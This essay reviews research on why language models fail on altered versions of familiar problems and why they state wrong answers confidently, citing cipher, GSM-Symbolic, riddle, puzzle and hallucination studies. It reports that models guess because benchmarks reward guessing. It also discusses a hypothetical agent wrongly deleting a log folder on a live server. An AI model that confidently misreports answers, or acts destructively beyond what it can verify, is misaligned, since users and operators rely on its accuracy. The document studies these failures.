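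### Likely answers to exact questions

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) predicted that because language models are trained to predict internet text, they would do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood has nothing to do with correctness. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. In one, the model had to decode a message by moving every letter back a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same for any message, but GPT-4 got 51% right when the message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. When asked to reverse a list of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

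GPT-4 also did better on common tasks than on rare ones. Shifting letters by 13 places is a standard joke cipher, and it appears online over 100 times as often as shifting them by 12. GPT-4 correctly decoded a sentence about something not being planned from the beginning when the shift was 13, but when the shift was 12 it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2.

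Bayes' rule gives one way to picture the effect. For an input $x$ and a possible answer $y$,

$$p(y\mid x)\propto p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$$

If the model decodes exactly, $p(x\mid y)$ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every other, so it doesn't matter how common the answer is as text. If the decoding is imprecise, $p(y)$ also affects the result. Suppose the right answer fits the coded message 100 times better than a wrong answer does, but the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common as text. The wrong answer is then ten times more probable, and it still reads well. The right action on a server is sometimes unusual, such as leaving a large folder of logs alone, and the same effect would make an agent more likely to take the usual action instead. The cipher results don't establish that this happens with commands, but they are a reason to test agents on cases where the right action is rare.

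A year later the team repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the gap between common and rare tasks had nearly closed on the original tests. The model got 100% on acronyms made from first letters and 99.9% on those made from second letters. A gap reappeared when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", the model was better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. Accuracy also still depended heavily on how likely the answer was, ranging on the cipher from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. So training for reasoning reduced the model's dependence on familiar patterns but did not remove it, at least in that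 model. An agent that can run Python could avoid the problem with ciphers by writing a three-line program, and McCoy and colleagues suggest something similar.

### New numbers and idle facts

GSM8K is a set of over 8,000 school mathematics questions that developers long used to compare models. Because the questions are public, a model may have been trained on them. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) therefore turned 100 of them into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, filled each template in 50 ways, and tested 25 models on the new questions. It also tested longer versions with additional conditions, and versions with an added remark irrelevant to the answer. The scores below, in per cent, come from two small open models and two of the strongest models in the study.

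| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two further conditions | Irrelevant remark added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The paper's weakest result for strong models is the one it became known for, that changing the numbers alone lowers performance. GPT-4o's score fell by only 0.1 points. o1-preview's fell by 3.3 points, which could easily be chance, because a score of 96% on 100 questions has a standard error of about two points. Critics have argued that Mirzadeh and colleagues used the wrong statistical test for this comparison, and the paper acknowledges that the drops would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. Adding conditions to the questions greatly lowered the small models' scores, but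 o1-preview scored about the same on longer questions as on shorter ones.

Adding the irrelevant remarks, however, lowered the score of every model in the table by at least 15 points. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and gave 185. Another question lists the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what Liam should pay now. The answer is \$291, but o1-preview took off 10% and gave \$261.90. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and without the remark, generally didn't help.

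The models' habit of using every number is reasonable for school questions, which rarely include a number that isn't needed, and pupils probably have the same habit. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that a pupil with real understanding wouldn't vary as the models did, but they didn't test any pupils. The habit is harder to defend in operations, where an alert about db-2 may arrive with hundreds of readings, most of them unrelated to the fault, and an agent that tries to use them all will often go wrong.

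### Defining a concept and using it

Exams for people rely on an assumption about how people misunderstand things. Someone who can define a haiku correctly can almost always recognise one, so the examiner doesn't need to show them a thousand poems. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, make this assumption explicit. Let $f$ be a way of interpreting a concept, a function that marks each possible example as valid (1) or invalid (0), and let $f^*$ be the correct one. A keystone is a smallest set of questions $S$ such that, for every interpretation $f$ that a human might hold,

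$$f(x)=f^*(x)\ \text{for all } x\in S \;\Rightarrow\; f=f^*$$

If a model can misinterpret a concept in ways no human would, it can answer every question in $S$ correctly and still have the concept wrong. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built.

To look for it, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in such a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. Across all the models, 94.2% of the definitions were right. After defining a concept correctly, the models still failed 40% of the time to write an example that met a set of constraints, and 40% of the time to edit an example as asked. They also misjudged whether a given example fit the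 concept about 27% of the time. The paper reports this last rate as 0.55 because it doubles the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

This is good evidence that you can infer less from a model's correct explanation than from a person's. How much less is hard to say, because the researchers did not measure how often people who can define these concepts fail the same tasks. They rely on examples of mistakes that they think no such person would make. Reciting a definition is also fairly weak evidence of understanding in people. Mancoridis and colleagues recognise this and tried requiring several correct uses as well as the definition before crediting a model with the concept. Models that passed this stricter test gave only modestly more reliable answers afterwards.

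They also asked each model to produce an example and then, in a separate conversation, asked it whether the example was valid. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in under 2%. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training, but it was no better at writing examples and worse at editing them. Evidently, a model can become more consistent without becoming much better at using what it knows. All of these models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones.

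### The dispute over long puzzles

The most disputed result of this kind came from Apple in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves $n$ disks from one peg to another, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves. In River Crossing, $n$ pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be left with whom. The models, which included o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to write out every move, and a program checked their answers. Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and each made 25 attempts at every size of puzzle.

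On small puzzles, models without extended reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. Reasoning helped on medium-sized ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Near that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. For the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers, the researchers then put the solution method in the prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. Accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

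The reply that drew the most blood was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which Lawsen (2025) wrote largely with Claude Opus. It makes three main objections:

- **Some of the puzzles had no solution.** With a boat for three people, River Crossing is impossible for six or more pairs, yet the checking program counted every such attempt as a failure. This objection is correct, and the results for those sizes are worthless. It leaves the smaller sizes untouched. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, where a solution in 11 moves exists.
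- **The answers were too long.** At about 10 tokens per move, a complete solution for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, more than the models had. But most of them collapsed before nine disks, and the solution for eight takes only about 2,600. Lawsen concedes this and suggests that the models stopped early by choice, citing an output in which a model explained that it was cutting the list short. That may account for some of the failures. It doesn't account for wrong moves in the middle of a list.
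- **The models could solve the puzzle in code.** Asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves, several models succeeded with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran too few trials to give reliable rates, but there is no particular reason to doubt the result.

The success with code shows that the models knew the method. Apple's own experiment also suggests this, because telling the models the method made no difference. They couldn't write out hundreds of steps without a mistake. That is a real limitation, but people share it, which is why they write programs. In operations, this is a reason to let agents run code rather than ask them to work through long procedures in prose. The failure is poor evidence that the models can't reason, but the success with code is also weak evidence that they can, because the recursive program for the Tower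 of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall.

The comparison between puzzles has received less attention and bears more directly on pattern matching. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, with its 31 moves, nearly every time. With ten disks it could get about 100 moves in before its first mistake. In River Crossing it usually went wrong after about four. Neither the token limit nor the impossible puzzles explain the difference, because a solution for three pairs is short and does exist. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that River Crossing puzzles with more than two pairs are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. This is a guess about training data that outsiders can't inspect, and River Crossing offers more choices at each step, so it may simply be harder per move. Still, it fits the cipher results, in which the model also did best at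 the variant it had most likely met before. (Mathematicians have separately tried to prove limits on what transformers can compute, which is a different kind of argument from a failed puzzle.)

### Six months on one benchmark

Several of these studies ended with broad statements about what language models can't do, and such statements have not held up well. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can adapt to environments it has not met before, all of which people can solve. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score, as later revised, was 0.50%, from Claude Opus 4.6. In July it reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. On 3 September 2026, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra, using the same standard harness it uses for every company's models. These later scores contradict any claim, based on the March figure,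 that such systems can't adapt to anything new.

On the same day, the foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra of 99.9%, using a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing context. The model was the same in both cases, so the 37-point difference comes from the software around it. Most of the apparent failure to adapt under the standard harness was therefore not due to a lack of ability in the model's weights. The most likely explanation is that the model lost track of what it had already found out, or had it in a form it couldn't use, although the two scores aren't enough to confirm this.

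An operator's poor result may be due more to the harness than to the model, in which case better software could fix it. But a company that runs GPT-6 Astra in its own harness can't count on the 99.9%, because it is buying only the model and OpenAI designed those features to suit its own models. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models. It has also said it isn't claiming the model is a general intelligence.

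The rise is impressive, but it doesn't measure how well models handle altered patterns. In an unfamiliar environment, the model has no well-known answer to fall back on, so it has to explore. The db-2 case is dangerous because it looks like many others. A system could become very good at exploring what is obviously new and still fail to notice that something apparently familiar has changed.

### Riddles without the trick

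Two studies from June 2026 tested directly for that failure in then-recent models such as GPT-5.4. Fascendini and colleagues took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solution is that his horse is named Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered each question ten times.

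The models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. The adults got 50.5% of the real riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. The earlier studies lacked this human comparison, which rules out the explanation that the altered versions are just harder. About 45% of the models' answers to the altered riddles were wrong because the model looked for a trick, and fewer than 5% were wrong for any other reason.

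The researchers also tested how well the models had memorised the original riddles by giving them the first 40% of each and asking for the rest. The better a model knew a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it, but also to get the altered version wrong. The simple formula for recognition predicts this when the change makes the known answer false. The adults read the same question and mostly weren't misled, which weakens the objection that asking how something is possible invites a clever answer by implying that it is puzzling.

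Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped the least, and it usually answered literally when the trick was removed. In more than a third of cases, each of the other eight models responded as if the trick were still there. All nine ran without extended reasoning and had to explain their answers in a single sentence, so the scores probably understate what the same models can do as agents, which can usually reason first.

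In the other study, reasoning helped but didn't solve the problem. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) gave eight models, each with and without step-by-step reasoning, 50 ordinary textbook probability exercises and 20 problems that tend to mislead intuition. Average accuracy was 96% on the first set and 59% on the second. The best result on the second was 84%, from GPT-5.4 with reasoning. The models were almost perfect on most of the famous paradoxes in their usual wording, but their accuracy fell by over 20% on average when the researchers disguised the paradoxes. The effect of the disguise may be larger than this, since some of the stronger models recognised the original anyway. The second set is small, and there are no human scores for it.

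One of the problems reverses the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another to reveal a sheep, and switching to the remaining door wins the car with probability 2/3. In the new version the contestant wants one particular sheep, which the host can't tell from the other. The host again opens a door with a sheep behind it, chosen at random if there are two, and it turns out to be the ordinary one. If the contestant first picked the wanted sheep, the host was certain to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant first picked the car, the chance of that was a half. A first pick of the ordinary sheep is no longer possible. So

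$$P(\text{first door has the wanted sheep})=\frac{\tfrac13\cdot 1}{\tfrac13\cdot 1+\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac12}=\frac23$$

and the contestant should stay. Several models recommended switching, which is the famous answer to the famous problem.

Avena and colleagues also added a wrong suggestion from the user to each problem, which ought to make no difference. A bare wrong answer lowered accuracy by 11% relative to the original score, and a wrong answer with a made-up justification by 7%. When the justification was one that another model had actually written, the fall was 34%. No model was immune, and step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection. Agents routinely read notes and messages that other agents have written, so this weakness may matter more to them than to a chatbot. (Tests of agents also find that they are sensitive to how an instruction is worded.)

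By late 2024, strong models had largely stopped making mistakes when a problem's names and numbers were changed, and they fail less on long puzzles when they can write code. In mid-2026, models still failed when a problem closely resembled a well-known one but a single detail made the usual answer wrong, as in the reversed Monty Hall puzzle. Both June studies came out before GPT-6 Astra, and its score on new environments can't show whether it still makes this mistake. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results suggest that the mistake isn't inevitable, but even GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched on got about one in six of the misleading probability problems wrong.

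## Why do models state wrong answers with confidence?

A model's wrong answer is often the right answer to a more familiar problem. That explains where the answer comes from, but not why the model gives it instead of expressing uncertainty.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that training on text makes a base model produce plausible falsehoods, and that the tests developers use afterwards reward the finished model for guessing. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. In April 2026 Nature published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), which opens with an example in which the researchers asked three chat assistants what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered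 "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none said it did not know or asked where the abbreviation came from.

### Is this output valid?

Someone who writes only true sentences about a subject must in some sense be able to tell true sentences from false ones. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a theorem about base models. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be a finite set of plausible texts, each of which is either valid (in the set $\mathcal{V}$) or an error (in the set $\mathcal{E}$). The training text follows a distribution $p$ that contains no errors at all, and the base model has learned a distribution $\hat p$. The model's error rate is the probability that it generates an error:

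$$\text{err}=\hat p(\mathcal{E})$$

Now give the same model a test in which every question is "Is this output valid?" Half the texts in the test are valid ones drawn from $p$, and the other half are errors drawn evenly from $\mathcal{E}$. The model's answer counts as "valid" if it gives the text a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. Let $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ be the share of these questions it gets wrong (the letters stand for "is it valid"). Then

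$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}-\frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|}-\delta$$

Here $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid texts, and $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of texts above the threshold. The last term, $\delta=|\hat p(\mathcal{T})-p(\mathcal{T})|$, is the absolute difference between the model's total probability for $\mathcal{T}$ and the true total.

The proof deals separately with the two kinds of mistake on the test:

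1. An error above the threshold gets the label "valid". It makes up $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ of the test, but the model generates it with probability greater than $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. So it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its failure rate on the test.
2. A valid text below the threshold gets the label "error". Suppose such texts make up a share $b$ of the training distribution, and therefore $b/2$ of the test. The model gives everything below the threshold a total probability within $\delta$ of $b$. The valid texts there can account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that, since each has a probability of $1/|\mathcal{E}|$ or less. The rest must be on errors.

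The theorem is only interesting if $\delta$ is small, and the log loss tends to make it small. If the model gave the texts in $\mathcal{T}$ too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by one factor and rescaling the whole distribution would lower the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ equals the size of the loss's slope in that direction, so $\delta$ is about zero once the model reaches a minimum. They describe this as a weak form of calibration. It concerns the probabilities of texts, whereas in the everyday sense a model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

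### Birthdays

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the training text states somebody's birthday 100 million times, and that 20 million of those statements are about people whose birthday appears only once. The share of one-off statements, the paper's "singleton rate", is then 20%. Alan Turing had the idea of using this share to estimate how much remains unseen. If a fifth of the statements so far are one-offs, about a fifth of the next statements will be about somebody new. The model can't infer a birthday from a name, so for these people it can only guess one of 365 dates, and it will nearly always be wrong. A base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, if the questions cover people in the same proportions as the training text.

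The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", which counts as valid. But a base model imitates its training text, and in most texts a writer who mentions a birthday also states the date. Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text doesn't solve the problem, because the model learns to produce them about as often as they appear in the text, not necessarily whenever it lacks the date.

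The exact result for $N$ training examples, with singleton rate $\text{sr}$ and at least $|\mathcal{E}_c|$ wrong answers to each question, is that with a probability of 99% or more

$$\text{err}\;\ge\;\text{sr}-\frac{2}{|\mathcal{E}_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt N}-\delta$$

With 364 wrong dates, 100 million examples and $\delta=0$, the correction terms reduce the bound by two percentage points, to 18%. Kalai and colleagues also describe a method that keeps $\delta$ at zero and has an error rate barely above 20%, so the bound is close to the best possible.

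This explains why models rarely get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, since those facts appear many times in the training data. It does not explain invented book and article references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Publications usually appear in many places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the network stores them badly. They also attribute letter-counting mistakes to a poor model. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

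The purpose of the big folder on db-2 is the same kind of fact as a birthday, but it never appears in the training text, while the birthday appears once. An agent can also usually look up what the folder is for.

### What the argument does not depend on

These errors come from fitting a model to the distribution of text, so they don't prove the critics' claim that predicting one token at a time leads to falsehoods. A system that generated whole paragraphs at once would make them too if it were fitted in that way. In the 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues explicitly reject the critics' reading, saying that their results would hold equally for a model that didn't predict the next word and wasn't a transformer. They add that, statistically, producing one word at a time matters no more in a language model than in a human speaker. (The Nature version refers to next-word pretraining because that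 is how companies train these models, but the theorem is the same.)

This weakens the critics' case less than it may seem to, because their better argument was about the training objective. The theorem supports that argument for base models by showing that a system that imitates text well will state falsehoods even if the text contains none. It doesn't show that the finished product has to do the same.

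OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), calls "hallucinations are inevitable" a common misconception because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. The preprint gives a trivial example of a program that never hallucinates: it answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The theorem implies that this program must have a large $\delta$, and it does, because its output is a very poor imitation of ordinary text. Post-training can move a model away from imitation in this way, so the open question is why it hasn't gone further.

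### Why guessing pays

Suppose a model's best guess at a question is right with probability $q$. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns none, the guess earns $q$ points on average. Guessing therefore scores higher on average than abstaining whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If an error costs $t/(1-t)$ points, the expected score of a guess is

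$$q-(1-q)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $q>t$. For $t=0.75$ the penalty is 3 points. A model that is 80% sure should answer, since it can expect $0.8-0.2\times3=0.2$ points. At 70% it can expect $0.7-0.3\times3=-0.2$ and should abstain. (The preprint gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip.)

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can have the same effect. If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, the basic training formula never raises the probability of "I don't know", because that reply is never rewarded. But it raises the probability of a guess whenever the guess is correct, even if that happens only one time in ten.

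Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, scores answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a decent answer that contains hallucinations. SWE-bench, one of the nine, tests models on real software repairs and gives a broken repair the same score as an honest report that the model couldn't find a fix.

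Results from two OpenAI models show how much this kind of grading hides. The researchers tested both models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In the first run, they didn't mention scoring. In the second, they told the models that only correct answers earn credit, so they should make their best guess. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
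|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, no rule stated | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, no rule stated | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has the higher accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini scores slightly higher. The table also shows that GPT-5-mini chose well when not to answer. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered voluntarily, but on only roughly 9% of the extra questions it answered under instruction, which added about 6 points of accuracy and 56 points of errors.

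### Stating the penalty in the question

Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, and some human exams do it. The researchers propose writing the scoring rule into the question, which they call an open rubric. A model could then guess when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high, and developers could compare models across several penalties without agreeing on the right one. The researchers also want the rubrics added to the main benchmarks, because they think one more specialist hallucination test would have little effect when so many other tests reward guessing.

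As a safeguard, the model in their experiment answers each question twice, independently, and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. The results below, in per cent, are for questions that included no scoring rule. The shares of wrong answers are differences between published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

| Model | Right, no safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, no safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
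|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The safeguard removed between a third and two thirds of the errors, yet a developer judging by accuracy alone would reject it for all four models. With an open rubric, it raised every model's score. When the question specified a penalty of 1 point, the gains ranged from 3 points for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 for GPT-5. When the question specified no penalty, the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead of abstaining, which raised scores by a point or two.

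Subtracting a point for each error also favours the safeguard when the rubric is hidden from the model, and by a wider margin for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, where the margin is about the same. With the open rubric, however, the safeguard no longer lowers plain accuracy, which is the figure developers advertise.

The results were less encouraging at higher penalties. When the question specified a penalty of 3 or 9 points for an error, all four models without the safeguard scored below zero. Each would have done better by answering "I don't know" to everything. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough.

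### Calibration and discrimination

To use such a rule well, a model needs to estimate how likely it is to be right. The estimate should have good calibration, which is agreement between stated confidence and actual success rate, and good discrimination, which is how well confidence scores separate successes from failures. A model can have either without the other. Discrimination is often measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

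Imagine three models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Average gap between confidence and success | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on all 100 answers, 60 right | 0 points | 0.50 |
| B | 99% on 60 answers, all right; 90% on 40, all wrong | 37 points | 1.00 |
| C | 90% on 60 answers, 54 right; 15% on 40, 6 right | 0 points | 0.88 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust. Model B is badly calibrated, but a company that noticed the pattern in its numbers could accept only answers above 95% and avoid all the wrong ones. If the company takes the numbers at face value and acts on everything above 75%, it acts on none of A's answers, on all of B's, including the 40 wrong ones, and on 60 of C's, of which 6 are wrong. Poor calibration is often easy to correct by moving the threshold,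 but poor discrimination is hard to correct because the confidence numbers lack the information needed to separate right answers from wrong ones.

A model can have low calibration error and still hallucinate often. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model which always answers wrongly and always reports 0% confidence has no calibration error.

Post-training has a mixed record here. The preprint reprints OpenAI's 2023 result for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the model gave options A to D matched its success rates well, and afterwards they matched less well. This change is partly desirable, since a model must depart from the distribution of its training text to stop stating falsehoods. But it can do so by abstaining more or by guessing more boldly, and the theorem doesn't determine which. The GPT-4 result also concerns the model's internal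 probabilities, which users of a chat assistant normally never see.

Training models to reason seems to have made them worse at abstaining, at least at first. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that a model should decline to answer definitively, for example because the answer is unknown, the question omits necessary information, or it rests on a false premise. Reasoning training reduced the models' ability to abstain by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, where such training is concentrated. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models do represent internally whether a problem has a solution, but often fail to say so when it has none. If that is right, the failure is what one would expect from training on tasks that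 always have an answer. Both studies date from the summer of 2025, and the models they tested are several generations old.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that runs independent tests of AI models, has tracked confident wrong answers since November 2025. Its *AA-Omniscience* (2025) asked difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and gave 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. On a scale from −100 to 100, the best model scored 4.8, and only three models got more answers right than wrong.

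A year later the results look much better. As of 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is probably larger than these scores suggest.

The highest accuracy belongs to Claude Fable 5.1, with 68%. From its two scores one can work out that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and left only about 10% unanswered or partly answered. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and did not fully answer some 37%. Which of them is better depends on the cost of a mistake:

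| Points lost per wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |

Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher when the penalty for an error is more than about half the credit for a right answer. The last row is calculated from published scores, and Claude might have abstained more if it had been told in the question that the penalty was 3.

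Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It therefore measures how often a model answers wrongly when it lacks the right answer. Claude Fable 5.1's rate works out at roughly 69%, although it is wrong on only 22% of all questions. The lowest rate on the current list is 4%, from Gemini 4 Argon. In April 2026, on the older questions, the lowest rate Artificial Analysis reported was 17%. A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. On the September 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the very small model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%. OpenAI makes the same point with the example that a model that knows no Māori can safely decline every question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to judge how far its knowledge goes.

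At least one prominent leaderboard has also changed its incentives. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* now bases 10% of the company's overall index on accuracy on these questions and another 5% on avoiding hallucination. Under those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results benefits from a further guess only if that guess is at least 58% likely to be right.

### Weaknesses of the incentive account

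The claim that grading causes models to guess is plausible, but the Nature experiment doesn't test it because the study didn't compare models trained under different scoring rules. The experiment shows that open rubrics would reward developers for adopting a safeguard. It is still only a prediction that developers would respond and that their models would then guess less in ordinary use.

The account also has trouble explaining differences between companies. In November 2025 all the large developers faced much the same leaderboards, yet Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate was less than a third of GPT-5's or Gemini 2.5 Pro's, according to Artificial Analysis. GPT-5-mini abstained on most of SimpleQA even though abstaining lowered its headline score. Developers can evidently train models to hold back, so public benchmarks can be only part of the cause. Blaming industry-wide benchmarks is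 also convenient for a company that makes models. That is a reason to want independent evidence for the rest of the account, though not an argument against its mathematics.

Changing the incentive in the prompt is not enough. The four models in the Nature experiment were told about the penalty and still answered too often. In another of the preprint's examples, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. A defender of the account can reply that years of training for exams without penalties produced a habit that one sentence in a prompt can't undo. That may well be true, but no published experiment has done the retraining needed to measure the size of the effect.

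Right-or-wrong grading explains guessing better than it explains the confident tone, because "Probably 30 September" would often earn the same mark as "30 September". Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their division into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out such hedged answers. The tone more likely comes from the training text, since obituaries and encyclopaedias state dates without hedging, but this is a conjecture.

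### Wrong actions

The theory is about statements and applies only partly to an agent's actions. The theorem assumes that the prompt and response alone determine whether the response is an error. Kalai and colleagues note that this excludes questions whose right answer depends on something outside the prompt, such as a question about phones from a user who means landlines. On a live server, the right action normally depends on something outside the prompt. Deleting a folder can be correct on one machine and cause serious damage on another, even if the agent's context is identical on both. An agent can also take a wrong action without stating anything false. For example, it may accurately report that files are old, large and named as logs, and then wrongly delete them.

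The scoring rule needs changing too, because doing nothing on a live system is rarely free. Let a right action earn 1 point, a wrong one cost $L$ and waiting cost $c$. Acting is then worthwhile if

$$q>\frac{L-c}{1+L}$$

With $L=3$ and $c=0$ the threshold is the familiar 75%. If the disk is about to fill up and waiting costs 1 point, it drops to 50%. If deleting the wrong files costs a thousand times what freeing the space is worth, it rises to about 99.9%, or 99.8% if waiting costs a point. An agent would need to estimate both costs as well as its own chance of being right, and factual tests measure neither. (Artificial Analysis observes that an attempt that might fail is often useful in other work, such as coding a new feature. That depends on failures being cheap and easy to notice.)

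Agents can also check before acting, which a quiz doesn't allow. The guess-or-abstain model leaves this option out, and some agent tests discourage the closest equivalent, asking a person. In one office-work test run by Artificial Analysis, the agent is told in its prompt that it cannot interact with the user and should "make reasonable assumptions when needed". Making assumptions instead of asking is sensible in an automated test but bad practice on a production database. Another Artificial Analysis test is closer to what operations require, because an agent that breaks any of the rules protecting existing data gets zero for the task, even if it completed most of the work.

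The biggest gap is errors that the model makes with high confidence. A penalty makes a model hold back when its estimated chance of being right falls below the threshold, which suits questions about obscure birthdays. It may not help with the altered riddles, because their familiar wording may make the wrong answer look nearly certain, much as a familiar name suppressed the refusal to answer in Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. If an agent is 99.95% sure that the folder on db-2 holds ordinary old logs, it will delete the folder even under the thousandfold penalty. Better incentives would help here only if training also taught the model to be less sure of cases that merely look familiar, and a test of obscure facts reveals little about whether it has learned this.

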